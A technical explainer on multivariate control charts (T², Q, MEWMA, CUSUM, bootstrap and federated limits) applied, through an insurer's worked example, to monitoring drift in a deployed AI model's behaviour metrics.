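The insurer's residual eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.2, so θ₁ = 0.5, θ₂ = 0.13, θ₃ = 0.035 and h₀ = 0.31. The three terms in the bracket are 1, 0.735 and −0.111. They sum to 1.62, and raising this to the power 1/0.31 gives 4.78. Multiplying by θ₁ gives a limit of 2.39.

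The statistician George Box had published a simpler approximation in 1954. It treats Q as g times a chi-square variable with h degrees of freedom, and chooses g and h so that the mean and variance are right:

g = θ₂/θ₁, h = θ₁²/θ₂

In the example, g = 0.26 and h = 1.92, which gives a limit of 2.35. With only two residual components, the exact limit can be calculated directly. It is 2.36, so both approximations are very close. Nomikos and MacGregor explain that the two agree because a standard approximation to the chi-square distribution turns Box's formula into nearly the same expression as Jackson and Mudholkar's.

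Box's version also works without the eigenvalues. If the baseline values of Q have mean m and variance v, then g = v/(2m) and h = 2m²/v. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) uses the same degrees of freedom for its Q limits. Nomikos and MacGregor warn that a few outliers or a small sample can distort these estimates.

Neither formula allows for errors in the estimated components, whereas the F-based limit for T² at least allows for errors in the mean and covariance. The model was fitted to the baseline windows, so their residuals tend to be smaller than those of new normal windows. The problem grows with the number of components. When Tamura and Tsujita tested their models on 10,000 new normal data points, the false-alarm rate for several models with many components was about 40%, not the intended 5%. To bring the rate below 5%, they had to make the limits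 two to three times higher.

Setting the limits on data not used in the fit avoids this problem. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025), which applies T² and Q to whole curves of measurements, takes both limits from a separate tuning set. *OperAItor* uses the larger of the theoretical limit and the 99th percentile of its training data. The insurer has too few windows for either method to work well, because the 99th percentile of 100 values depends almost entirely on the largest one or two.

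### Testing two windows

With the model finished, the insurer tests two new days. On the first, all four metrics are well above their means. On the second, answers are longer than usual but contain fewer lists. The metrics are in standard deviations from the baseline mean:

| Window | Length | Lists | Tool calls | Citations | T² (limit 9.9) | Q (limit 2.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift within the retained subspace | +2.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.8 | **11.7** | 0.1 |
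| Broken correlation | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0.1 | **3.1** |

The first day's scores on the four components are 5.4, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so T² is 5.4²/2.5 + 0²/1.0 = 11.7 and Q is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.1. The second day's scores are 0.5, 0, 1.3 and 1.2, so T² is 0.5²/2.5 = 0.1 and Q is 1.3² + 1.2² = 3.1. The first day raises an alarm only on the T² chart, and the second only on the Q chart. Separate charts for the four metrics, with limits at three standard deviations, would not have raised an alarm on either day.

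Hotelling's original T², which uses all four components, would also have missed both days. It is 12.1 for the first day and 12.9 for the second, below its limit of 14.7 for four dimensions. It does better when a shift affects all the components moderately. If a window is two standard deviations from the mean along each of the four, the full T² is 16 and raises an alarm. The insurer's two charts raise no alarm in this case, because the retained T² is only 8 and Q is only 2.0.

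### Faults that the charts miss

The retained T² responds only to movement in the retained subspace, and Q responds only to movement in the residual subspace. Q would still be zero if every metric rose by ten standard deviations at once.

Because Q does not divide by the variance, it is also less sensitive to residual directions with smaller variance. A shift of three standard deviations along component 3 adds 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 to Q, which alone exceeds the limit. The same shift along component 4 adds only 9 × 0.2 = 1.8.

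In Nomikos and MacGregor's data from a real reactor, four measurements temporarily departed from their usual courses during one batch, at a stage when most measurements normally stay flat. The retained components gave little weight to this stage, so the fault showed up clearly in the residuals but the scores responded slowly. That batch's product was of borderline quality. Four other batches had poor or borderline product but ordinary scores and residuals, because the cause had not affected any measured variable.

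Both charts have only an upper limit, so they do not raise an alarm when behaviour becomes less variable. If an update made the model's answers more uniform from day to day without changing the averages, T² and Q would usually fall. Bersimis and colleagues describe separate charts for changes in the covariance matrix, but these need many observations for each plotted point.

### How an extra component moves a fault between charts

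Suppose a window's length and tool calls are one standard deviation above their means, and its lists and citations are one below. The window lies entirely along component 3, with a score of 2.0. If the insurer retains two components, Q is 4.0, which triggers an alarm. If it retains three, Q is zero and T² is 2.0²/0.3 = 13.3. This exceeds the three-component T² limit of 12.3, so the alarm comes from the T² chart instead.

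A slightly smaller fault along component 3 would go undetected in the model with three components. A score of 1.7 on that component gives a Q of 2.9 in the model with two components, which raises an alarm, but a T² of only 9.6 in the model with three, which does not. Faults along component 4 are easier to detect in the model with three components, because Q no longer includes component 3 and its limit falls from 2.4 to 1.3. A score of 1.3 on component 4 gives a Q of 1.7, which raises an alarm only in that model.

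In a simulated plant, Tamura and Tsujita found that for a fault close to one component, Q tended to be most sensitive just before the model retained that component, and T² was most sensitive with at least one more component than that. For three sensor faults, the best numbers of components were 4, 12 and 13 for Q, but 8, 14 and 14 for T². The usual rules for choosing the number of components gave 2 to 8, which would have been poor choices for two of the three faults. Tamura and Tsujita suggest using two models side by side, with one more component for T² than for Q.

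Their method of choosing the number of principal components requires examples of the faults to be detected, which an operator of a new AI model rarely has. They also suggest charting PCA models of every size if computing power allows. This avoids having to choose a number, but each additional chart adds false alarms.

### One false-alarm rate for two charts

If T² and Q each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and are independent, the probability that at least one of them raises a false alarm is

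1 − (1 − 0.01)² = 1.99%

The insurer then gets a false alarm every 50 days on average, not every 100. For normal data the two statistics are independent when the parameters are known, because they use different components. To get a joint rate α, each chart needs the rate

1 − √(1 − α)

which is 0.501% for a joint rate of 1%. Simply halving the joint rate gives 0.5%, and this keeps the joint rate at or below 1% even if the statistics are dependent. In the example, the T² limit rises from 9.9 to 11.4 and the Q limit from 2.4 to 2.8. Both test windows still raise an alarm.

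Published studies often omit this adjustment, which makes their results hard to compare, since a method with two uncorrected charts can detect more faults simply because it raises more alarms. Tas and del Castillo (2025), in *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning*, write that explicit consideration of the adjustment "appears to be absent in the literature", but there are exceptions. *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023) applies the square-root formula to pairs of T² and Q charts. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, makes a similar correction for five T² charts, dividing an overall false-alarm rate of 0.27% into 0.054% for each.

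Another solution is to combine the statistics. Yamanaka, Namba and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, wanted a display that staff at a wastewater plant could understand easily, so they averaged the two after dividing each by its limit:

C = ½(Q/Q limit + T²/T² limit)

They set the limit for C at 1. C is 0.61 for the first test window and 0.66 for the second, so it misses both, because it averages a high value of one statistic with a low value of the other. In the example, a limit of 1 gives a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1%. A limit of about 0.7 would raise the rate to 1% but still miss both windows. Separate charts with corrected limits are better for faults that affect only one of the two subspaces.

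*OperAItor* reduces false alarms by waiting until a statistic has exceeded its limit three times in a row. It samples every half minute, so the delay is short. With daily windows, a fault that has a 60% chance of exceeding the limit each day would first exceed it after 1.7 days on average, but would take about nine days to exceed it three times in a row.

### The cost of many dimensions

The chance that a T² chart detects a shift depends on the size of the shift relative to normal variation. If the mean moves by δ, the *squared scaled distance* is

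δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

which statisticians call the noncentrality parameter. For a shift along one component, it is the square of the shift in standard deviations. With known parameters, Bersimis and colleagues note, the ARL after a shift depends on δ and Σ only through this number. The direction of the shift doesn't matter. For a given shift and false-alarm rate, however, the number of dimensions matters a great deal. At the 1% level, a shift with a squared scaled distance of 10 gives these results:

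| Dimensions in T² | Limit | Chance of an alarm in one window | Mean windows to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 37.6 | 0.19 | 5 |
| 50 | 76.2 | 0.09 | 11 |

The shift always raises the average T² by 10. In two dimensions the normal average is 2, and the limit is only about 7 above it. In fifty dimensions the normal average is 50, and the limit is 26 above it, because random variation in the 48 unaffected directions also contributes to T². Adding a metric that responds to no likely fault therefore makes the chart worse.

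These figures assume that the operator knows the true mean and covariance. With 50 metrics and only 100 baseline windows, the F-based limit is about 195 instead of 76, and the chart would miss most shifts of this size. If the baseline has no more windows than metrics, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the operator cannot compute the full T².

PCA reduces this problem for faults within the retained subspace. But Tas and del Castillo object that using T² and Q together effectively monitors the whole space, with some dimensions given priority. A fault in the residual subspace still has to stand out from the normal variation of every residual component. Their method replaces both charts with a single chart of each observation's distance from a curved surface fitted to the baseline data. In their simulations, it performed about as well as methods that first reduce the dimensions,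 and sometimes better. They also criticise much of the earlier evidence for monitoring methods of this kind because it often came from a single run of one simulated chemical plant.

### Charts for slow drift

Like the insurer's chart for refusals alone, T² and Q use only the current window, so they are slow to detect small shifts. Suppose an update moves the insurer's model by one standard deviation along component 1, and the baseline parameters are known. Then the squared scaled distance is 1, the chance of a T² alarm is about 4% a day, and the average delay is 25 days.

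The *multivariate exponentially weighted moving average* (MEWMA) shortens this delay. It is a running average of the vectors in which older windows count less and less. Lowry and colleagues introduced it in *A Multivariate Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (1992). For centred vectors x and a smoothing weight r between 0 and 1, the average after window i is

Zᵢ = r xᵢ + (1 − r)Zᵢ₋₁

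starting from Z₀ = 0. In normal operation its covariance settles at r/(2 − r) times Σ, the covariance of a single window. The chart plots the squared scaled distance of Z:

[(2 − r)/r] × ZᵢᵀΣ⁻¹Zᵢ

After a lasting shift δ, the mean of Z approaches δ, but Z varies much less than a single window does. The shift's squared scaled distance therefore eventually grows by the factor (2 − r)/r. With r = 0.1 the factor is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so the squared distance for the insurer's shift is eventually 19 instead of 1. It reaches about 8 after ten windows and 15 after twenty. A weight of r = 0.05 would give a factor of 39 but build up more slowly, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary T² chart.

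Successive values of Z are correlated, so analysts usually find the limit by simulation. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses 100,000 simulated runs to find a limit that gives one false alarm every 720 hours on average. *Covariate-Dependent Functional Principal Component Analysis for SHM* (2026), a paper on monitoring structures for damage, applies the MEWMA to component scores and draws blocks of consecutive days from the baseline data so that the simulated runs keep any dependence between neighbouring days.

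A MEWMA of the retained scores can't detect a slow change in the residual subspace. The insurer could smooth the residual scores in the same way and compute Q from the result. With r = 0.1, smoothing reduces the variance of each score to one nineteenth of its original value, so Q would also reveal a slow break in the correlations sooner.

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts can also work with vectors, subtracting a fixed allowance at every step. In a version that Bersimis and colleagues describe, due to the statistician Ronald Crosier, the steps are:

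1. Add the new deviation from the baseline mean to the previous sum S, and calculate the scaled length C of the result.
2. If C is no more than the allowance a, reset S to zero. Otherwise multiply the result by 1 − a/C, which shortens it by a.
3. Raise an alarm if the scaled length of S exceeds the limit.

The allowance, a, is usually half the scaled distance of the shift the operator wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, a is 0.5, and the sum grows by about 0.5 per window on average once it has moved away from zero. The chart has to add vectors because adding T² values loses the direction of the deviations. If a metric is high one day and low the next, the two deviations cancel in a sum of vectors, but both increase a sum of T² values. Bersimis and colleagues report that CUSUM charts of T² values have poor run lengths, and that the MEWMA detects shifts at least as well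 as Crosier's chart.

Both methods also amplify errors in the baseline mean, because the error looks just like a small, lasting shift. For two components and n baseline windows, the squared scaled distance between the estimated and true means averages 2/n. With 100 windows and r = 0.1, this adds about 0.4 (19 × 0.02) to the MEWMA statistic, which normally averages 2. With 20 windows it adds 1.9, almost doubling the average and making false alarms much more frequent. An operator with a short baseline should use a larger r or a higher limit.

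The MEWMA is less suitable for sudden faults. With r = 0.1, a fault that lasts one day and has a squared scaled distance of 25 adds only about 5 to the MEWMA statistic, but it adds the full 25 to T². The MEWMA also responds more slowly if chance variation has already moved Z in the opposite direction to a new shift. Lowry and colleagues therefore recommend always using a Hotelling T² chart alongside a MEWMA or CUSUM chart. If an insurer uses T², Q and a MEWMA together and wants about one false alarm every 100 days in total, it should set each chart to give one about every 300 days.

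## Checking whether the limits hold on data from AI models

The T² and Q limits in the insurer's example depend on four assumptions: that behaviour vectors follow a normal distribution, that windows are independent, that the normal pattern lies close to a flat subspace, and that the baseline period resembles the period in which the charts will run. Data from AI models can violate all four. In one published test on an image classifier, most charts with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised alarms on 30 to 60% of unchanged images, largely because the baseline did not resemble later use.

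### Distributions that are not normal

A metric averaged over a window of many independent interactions is nearly normally distributed, even if its values for individual interactions are not. But averaging does not remove real differences between days. A few unusual days, such as those with storms, give the metrics *heavy tails*, meaning extreme values occur more often than the normal distribution predicts.

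Suppose the insurer's two retained scores have the expected variances but follow a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal. With known parameters, the 1% limit for T² is 9.2, but the actual false-alarm rate is 3%. The relative increase is larger at stricter limits. At the 0.1% limit of 13.8, the actual rate is 1.3%, thirteen times the nominal rate.

Light tails have the opposite effect. If a metric has one value on weekdays and another on weekends, the weekend value is about 1.6 standard deviations from the overall mean, so a fault that made a Tuesday look like a Sunday would raise no alarm. The insurer can correct this by subtracting separate means for weekdays and weekends.

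Another remedy is to use ranks, which do not require a normal distribution. Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, rank new data by *data depth*, a measure of how central a point is within a reference sample. Halfspace depth, for example, considers every plane through the point and takes the smallest share of the sample that lies on one side. Mahalanobis depth is

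depth = 1 / (1 + D²)

where D² is the squared scaled distance from the sample mean. Their chart calculates what share of the reference sample is at least as outlying as the new point, and raises an alarm if the share is 5% or less. The false-alarm rate is then about 5% for any distribution, provided that new data come from the same distribution as the reference sample.

The squared Mahalanobis distance, D², is Hotelling's T² with all components retained. A chart of Mahalanobis depth is therefore a T² chart with an empirical limit, the 95th percentile of the reference values, so tests of the depth chart also test that T² chart.

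### Dependence within and between windows

When neighbouring observations resemble each other, a window's average varies more than it would with independent ones. If the correlation between observations k steps apart is φᵏ, the variance of the average of n observations grows by the factor

1 + 2 × [(1 − 1/n)φ + (1 − 2/n)φ² + … + (1/n)φⁿ⁻¹]

For windows of seven observations and φ = 0.3, the factor is 1.68. A T² chart of two such metrics with a limit of 11.8 would give one false alarm per 370 windows if the observations were independent. An operator that ignores the factor gets one every 34 windows.

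*Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T² chart* (Ahmadi Nadi, Celano and Steiner, 2025) derives the covariance for several metrics, allowing each metric to depend on the earlier values of the others. In its simulations, false alarms became more frequent as either kind of dependence grew. Using the correct covariance restores the false-alarm rate, but the chart still detects changes more slowly than it does with independent observations. With three metrics and windows of 15 observations, the chart took an average of 2.2 windows to detect a particular shift when observations were independent, and 68 windows when each observation kept 70% of the previous one's deviation from the mean.

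A common alternative is to fit a time-series model and chart only its prediction errors. Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues found that this detected changes more slowly than charting the original data with the correct covariance. In one strongly dependent case, the average delay was 228 windows with prediction errors and 95 with the original data. They assumed that all parameters were known and that separate windows were independent, and they did not use data from AI models. An operator does not need their formula if it estimates the covariance from the variation between whole baseline windows, because that variation already includes the effect of dependence within them.

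Dependence between windows affects T² and running averages differently. If the covariance estimate is accurate, T² still exceeds its 1% limit in 1% of normal windows, but the false alarms come in clusters. A MEWMA combines neighbouring windows, so its variance grows. If scores on neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5 that fades in the same way as before, and the smoothing weight is 0.1, the variance is larger by the factor

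(1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 2.6

With this correlation between days and two components, the MEWMA exceeds its nominal 1% limit in 17% of normal windows. The operator can correct for this by multiplying the limit by 2.6 or by simulating a new one from blocks of consecutive days. The correlation also reduces the information in the data, so a mean estimated from 100 days is only about as precise as one from 34 independent days.

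### Curved patterns

PCA describes the normal pattern with straight directions, but metrics can be related along a curve. Suppose the insurer's model makes the fewest tool calls on days with ordinary answer lengths, and more when answers are unusually short or long. Let a be answer length and b tool calls, both in standard deviations from their means, with

b = (a² − 1)/√2

If a is normally distributed, the two metrics are uncorrelated, so PCA treats them as unrelated. With both components retained, T² = a² + b² = (a⁴ + 1)/2. T² exceeds 9.2 whenever answer length is more than 2.04 standard deviations from its mean, which happens on 4.1% of normal days instead of the intended 1%.

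The chart also misses real faults. On a day with average answer length, b should be −0.7. If it is +1.5 instead, T² is only 2.25.

Text embeddings can be strongly curved. Kaleche embedded newsgroup posts with a model that produces 384 numbers per text. PCA needed 160 components to explain 90% of the variance, but the estimated *intrinsic dimension* was about 8. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on a curved surface, as latitude and longitude locate a place on a globe. For two larger embedding models, with 768 and 1,024 numbers per text, the estimates were about 7 and 9.

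Averaging over windows does not reduce the number of components needed to explain a given share of the variance. If every window is a random sample of the same kind of text, each component keeps its share, and explaining 90% of the variance still takes 160 components. A baseline of 100 windows can determine at most 99 components, which is too few.

Using 160 dimensions also makes T² much less sensitive. The shift with a squared scaled distance of 10 would have a 34% chance of detection on an eight-dimensional chart, but has only a 4% chance in 160 dimensions. Keeping only the first eight straight components would not solve the problem, because much of the normal variation would then move into Q.

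An operator can look for curvature by plotting Q against each retained score. If Q is usually low in the middle and high at both ends, the pattern is curved. Adding the square of a metric as another entry in the vector can straighten a simple curve. In the insurer's example, b rises linearly with a², so PCA would find the relation. For embeddings, an operator can fit separate models to different types of request, or use a method for curved surfaces such as Tas and del Castillo's.

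### Baselines taken from training data

Malinovskaya and colleagues tested their charts on a neural network that sorts small colour images into ten classes, such as ships and frogs. They trained it on 50,000 images, and it classified 90.4% of 10,000 test images correctly. For each image, they recorded 16 numbers from the layer before the output and compared them with those from a reference sample of training images from the class the network had predicted. The test images represented normal operation. To represent a change, they used 400 images of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets, none of which belonged to the ten classes.

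The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%. The results for Mahalanobis depth depended heavily on the choice of reference sample:

| Reference sample | Alarms on unchanged images | Alarms on images of new classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 most confident training images per class | 51% | 92% |
| 3,000 most confident per class | 43% | 88% |
| 4,000 most confident per class | 34% | 79% |
| 2,000 to 4,000 random images per class | 21% | 62% |
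| 30,000 images from all classes together | 15% | 19% |

Other methods did little better. When the reference sample consisted of the images classified with the most confidence, all the depth measures and most of the competing methods raised alarms on 30 to 60% of unchanged images. The one exception, a method based on local density, raised alarms on 7% of unchanged images but on only 5 to 10% of images from new classes. With 3,000 reference images, one version of projection depth raised alarms on 39% of unchanged images and 86% of images from new classes, close to the rates for Mahalanobis depth, but it usually took more than ten seconds per image to compute.

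Much of the excess in alarms comes from the reference samples. Non-normality cannot explain it, because these limits use ranks. A network fits its training images more closely than new ones, and Malinovskaya and colleagues used as references the training images it classified with the highest confidence. These images form a tight cluster, so many ordinary test images lie outside it. Using 4,000 of the 5,000 training images in each class adds less typical examples and reduces the alarms. Selecting images at random reduces them further, and sample size then hardly matters.

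Misclassified images also caused false alarms. With the most confident images as reference, about 92% of misclassified images raised alarms, because the charts compared them with the wrong class. Such alarms might be useful to an operator, but a steady error rate of 10% is not drift. In the experiment with random reference samples, about 13% of correctly classified images must have raised alarms even if every misclassified image did. Using a single reference sample for all classes avoids comparisons with the wrong class, but the chart then detects few of the new images.

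The results on text were worse. A small network sorted questions into four categories with 81% accuracy, and questions from two new categories were used to simulate drift. With 400 reference questions per category, the Mahalanobis chart raised alarms on 68% of questions from the original four categories but only 58% of questions from the new ones. With 600, the rates were 35% and 30%. The network was much simpler than a current language model, so these rates may not apply to such models.

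Operators chart averages over many interactions, and averaging makes an unrepresentative baseline more harmful. When Malinovskaya and colleagues averaged the ranks of five images at a time, with 3,000 reference images per class, the alarm rate on unchanged data rose from 43% to 75%. Averaging reduces random variation but does not reduce a systematic difference between training and test data. A difference of a tenth of one interaction's standard deviation equals ten standard errors in a window of 10,000 independent interactions. An operator should therefore take its baseline from live traffic after deployment, leaving out any of its conversations that it used to fine-tune the model.

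### Control charts for medical images

A similar problem with simpler charts appears in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration and two universities. They wanted to detect types of image that a medical AI model is not designed to process. They used a neural network to turn each image into a list of features, then measured how far this list was from the average training image, using either scaled distance or the angle between the two lists. They set limits three standard deviations on either side of the mean.

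In the computed tomography (CT) test, the normal images were horizontal slices through the body, and the wrong ones were vertical slices. With features from networks trained to tell the two apart, the charts detected 97 to 99% of the wrong slices. But they also raised alarms on 15 to 17% of the normal ones, compared with the 0.27% expected for normally distributed data. Non-normality alone cannot explain this, because at most one ninth (11%) of any distribution lies more than three standard deviations from its mean. The distances must have been distributed differently in the test and training images.

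The features also mattered greatly. A network trained only to reproduce CT images gave false alarms on no more than about 1% of normal slices, but it detected at most 1.4% of the wrong ones.

Charts for chest X-rays worked better. Their features came from networks trained to distinguish healthy from abnormal chests, without examples of the wrong image types. The charts detected 93 to 98% of other medical images and raised false alarms on 1 to 6% of chest X-rays. Children's chest X-rays were harder to distinguish from adults', and the chart detected 89% of them, with false alarms on 11% of adult images.

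Zamzmi and colleagues then simulated 60 days of operation, using 100 real images a day and introducing the drift artificially. During the first 30 days, up to 1% of each day's images were of the wrong type. The share then rose to 3–5% for CT and 2–4% for X-rays. A chart of daily averages with three-standard-deviation limits gave one alarm for CT, on day 37, and none for X-rays. A CUSUM chart detected both changes within one to four days, depending on its allowance, with no earlier false alarms.

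The limits may explain part of this difference. According to the paper, the standard deviation came from individual images. The average of 100 independent images has a standard deviation only a tenth as large, so limits based on individual images would be far too wide for daily averages.

The simulation also provides little evidence about the CUSUM chart's false-alarm rate. If days were independent, a chart with a 9.5% chance of a false alarm each day would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 30 days. When the change was the introduction of children's X-rays, the CUSUM chart did raise several false alarms before those X-rays appeared.

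### Limits for charts of prediction errors

Charts of behaviour can miss concept drift. An operator that later learns the correct answers can chart the model's *score vector* instead. This is the derivative of one observation's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which is different from a score in PCA. It gives the direction to change the parameters to fit that observation better. In a simple linear regression with input x, the entry for the constant term is proportional to the prediction error, and the entry for the slope is proportional to the error times x.

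If the fit has no penalty term, the score vectors of the training data average exactly zero, because the parameters already give the best fit. If the relation between inputs and correct outputs later changes, the average moves away from zero, and a MEWMA can detect the shift. The method needs the model's parameters as well as the correct outputs, so it would suit an insurer's own model for predicting claims, but not a language model the insurer can reach only through an API.

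*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) shows how hard it is to set the limit for such a chart. An earlier method fitted the model to half the data and calculated the limit from the other half. In a simulation with 2,000 training observations and a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the actual rate was over 6%. The limit was based on 1,000 MEWMA values, of which only one should exceed a 0.1% limit, and neighbouring values were almost identical because the smoothing weight was 0.01. Wu and Apley estimate that the earlier method needs at least 10,000 observations for setting a 0.1% limit.

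Their own method uses all the data for both purposes. It is a nested bootstrap, meaning that it draws random samples from the existing data at two levels:

1. Draw as many observations as the training data contain, with replacement. About 63% of the original observations appear at least once, and the other 37% are left out.
2. Fit the model to the drawn sample and calculate the score vectors of the left-out observations.
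3. Draw a long series from these score vectors to represent future data, and calculate its MEWMA and T². Do this 200 times.
4. Repeat the first three steps 100 times, which gives 20,000 simulated series. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the limit at each time step is the value that 20 of them exceed.

Refitting the model in every round is essential. The fitted parameters contain estimation errors, so the score vectors of new data do not average exactly zero even when nothing has changed. A MEWMA amplifies this offset, just as it amplifies an error in the baseline mean. An operator that instead resampled the training scores, which do average zero, would leave out the offset, understate the variability and set the limit too low.

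The nested bootstrap includes the offset but adds an error in the other direction. The left-out observations are only 37% of the data, and their own average varies by chance. Relative to the covariance of one score vector, the offset has a variance of 1/n for real future data but 1/n + 1/(0.368n), or 3.72/n, in the bootstrap. With smoothing weight r, the long-run variance of the simulated MEWMA is therefore too large by the factor

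[r/(2 − r) + 3.72/n] / [r/(2 − r) + 1/n]

The factor is 1.25 for r = 0.01 and n = 2,000, and 1.43 for r = 0.1 and n = 100. Wu and Apley divide each simulated MEWMA by the square root of the factor. They found that without this correction, the limits were usually far too high and the chart missed changes it could have detected.

In the simulation with 2,000 observations, the corrected limits kept the false-alarm rate near 0.1%, although 50 repetitions are too few to measure such a small rate well at each time step. A second simulation, of two masses connected by springs, used a small neural network and 8,000 repetitions. The corrected limits again kept the rate near or below 0.1%, while the earlier method's rate was almost 100 times the nominal rate in one setting. The corrected limits assume independent observations, so an operator with dependent data would have to draw blocks of consecutive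 observations instead of single ones.

### Setting limits from held-out windows

An operator can use its baseline windows to check the limits before monitoring begins:

1. Sort the windows by time and fit the model to the earlier part, for example the first 60 of 100 days. If neighbouring days are strongly correlated, skip a few days before the held-out part begins. Dividing the days at random would put neighbouring days in both parts and hide slow changes.
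2. Keep the means, standard deviations, components and limits fixed, and calculate T² and Q for the held-out windows.
3. Count the windows above each limit. With 40 independent held-out windows and a 1% limit, the expected number is 0.4, and the chance of three or more is less than 1%. Three alarms on one chart are therefore good evidence that something is wrong.
4. If there are too many alarms, look for the cause. In 100 independent windows, the correlation between neighbouring scores will usually be between −0.2 and 0.2. A plot of Q against the scores can reveal curvature, and alarms that become more frequent over time suggest that the baseline is out of date.
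5. If normal operation explains the alarms, set new limits from the held-out windows.

A count of zero alarms in 40 windows proves little, since a chart with a false-alarm rate of 7% has a 5% chance of raising none.

The simplest new limit is one of the held-out values. If the operator puts the limit at the tenth-highest of 999 independent values, the false-alarm rate will be 1% on average, but chance can make it higher or lower. The table shows the range that contains the actual rate nine times out of ten:

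| Held-out windows | Value used as the limit | Likely false-alarm rate | Time needed with daily windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Highest | 0.05 to 3.0% | 3 months |
| 499 | 5th-highest | 0.4 to 1.8% | 16 months |
| 999 | 10th-highest | 0.5 to 1.6% | 2.7 years |
| 1,999 | 20th-highest | 0.7 to 1.4% | 5.5 years |
| 9,999 | 100th-highest | 0.8 to 1.2% | 27 years |

Kaleche used 2,000 normal windows to set a 1% limit, so about 20 were above it. Another experiment used only 120 windows to set limits meant to give one false alarm per 100 windows.

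An operator whose provider replaces the model every few months cannot collect 2,000 daily windows. Collecting 2,000 hourly windows would take 12 weeks, but hourly windows are less independent, and the sampling error of each rate is about five times as large as in a daily window. Hourly rates also follow a daily cycle, so the operator would have to subtract a separate mean for each hour of the day.

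When the record is short, a limit calculated from all the held-out values is less erratic than one set by a single extreme value. For Q, the operator can put the mean and variance of the held-out values into Box's approximation. The resulting limit accounts for the larger residuals of new windows but still depends on an assumed distribution shape. For T², the operator can use the higher of the F-based and empirical limits, which makes too many false alarms less likely but means missing more small changes.

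For a MEWMA, a *block bootstrap* is more useful. The operator draws blocks of consecutive days, joins them into long artificial series, and finds the limit that gives the desired rate of false alarms. Blocks of one or two weeks preserve the weekly cycle and most of the dependence between neighbouring days. As in Wu and Apley's method, the operator should refit the model in each round and draw the future series from days that the fit did not use. This does not work for a chart of single windows, because the simulated series never contain a day more extreme than the worst one on record. A MEWMA combines many days, so new sequences of the same days can produce new extremes.

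Pooling also shortens the time needed to set an empirical limit. If five insurers with similar normal patterns each hold out 100 days, together they have 500 windows, which would take one insurer 16 months to collect. The gain is smaller if the same events affect all five on the same day.

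## Fitting one PCA model without exchanging records

Operators that measure the same variables can fit one PCA model to all their baseline windows without sharing them. PCA requires only the overall means and covariances, which the operators can compute exactly from summaries of their separate data. Operators need more elaborate methods when the summaries are also confidential or when they hold different variables.

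### Rebuilding the pooled covariance

Suppose operator l has nₗ windows, with mean vector mₗ and covariance matrix Sₗ, and all operators together have n windows. The common mean is the weighted average

m = (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + …) / n

The *pooled covariance* measures deviations from this common mean. Each deviation has two parts:

x − m = (x − mₗ) + (mₗ − m)

To get the covariance, multiply each deviation by its own transpose and add the results over the operator's windows. The cross-terms vanish, because deviations from the operator's own mean add up to zero. The first part leaves (nₗ − 1)Sₗ and the second leaves nₗ(mₗ − m)(mₗ − m)ᵀ. Adding these over all operators and dividing by n − 1 gives

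S = [Σ(nₗ − 1)Sₗ + Σnₗ(mₗ − m)(mₗ − m)ᵀ] / (n − 1)

The first sum contains the variation within operators and the second contains the differences between their means. Here is the result for two insurers and two metrics, with answer length in tokens and list share in percent:

| | Windows | Mean length | Mean list share | Variance of length | Covariance | Variance of list share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
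| Insurer A | 60 | 210 | 30 | 100 | 18 | 9 |
| Insurer B | 40 | 220 | 28 | 144 | 27 | 9 |
| Pooled | 100 | 214 | 29.2 | 140.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 |

For the variance of length, the variation within insurers contributes 59 × 100 + 39 × 144 = 11,516. A's mean is 4 tokens below the common mean and B's is 6 above it, which adds 60 × 16 + 40 × 36 = 2,400. The total is 13,916, and dividing by 99 gives 140.6.

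The correlation is 0.60 at A and 0.75 at B but only 0.44 when pooled, because the insurer with longer answers uses fewer lists. Merging the two raw tables would also give 0.44, so the drop comes from pooling different operators, not from the federated computation.

A server then scales the pooled covariance to a correlation matrix, finds the components, and sends the model and limits back. Each insurer scores its own new windows. With one component retained, a day with 235 tokens and a list share of 22% has a T² of 0.1 and a Q of 8.2. Q exceeds its 1% limit of 3.7, so the day raises an alarm.

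T² and Q depend on the baseline only through its means, standard deviations, components and eigenvalues. The limits from the formulas depend only on the eigenvalues, the number of windows and the number of components. Exact federation gives the same values for all of these as merging the data would, apart from rounding, so it does not by itself change any alarms. If the false-alarm rate changes after several operators join their models, the cause must be something else, such as differences between the operators, approximation or privacy noise.

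The operators must not standardize their metrics separately before they compute the summaries, since this would produce a different model. Other steps also work with summaries:

- An operator that finds a faulty baseline window removes it and sends new summaries.
- To test how well the model fits an operator that did not contribute to it, the server leaves out that operator's summaries and refits.
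- To set an empirical limit, each operator counts its held-out windows above several candidate limits, and the server adds the counts.

Medians and many other estimates that resist outliers are not available this way, because they require more than sums.

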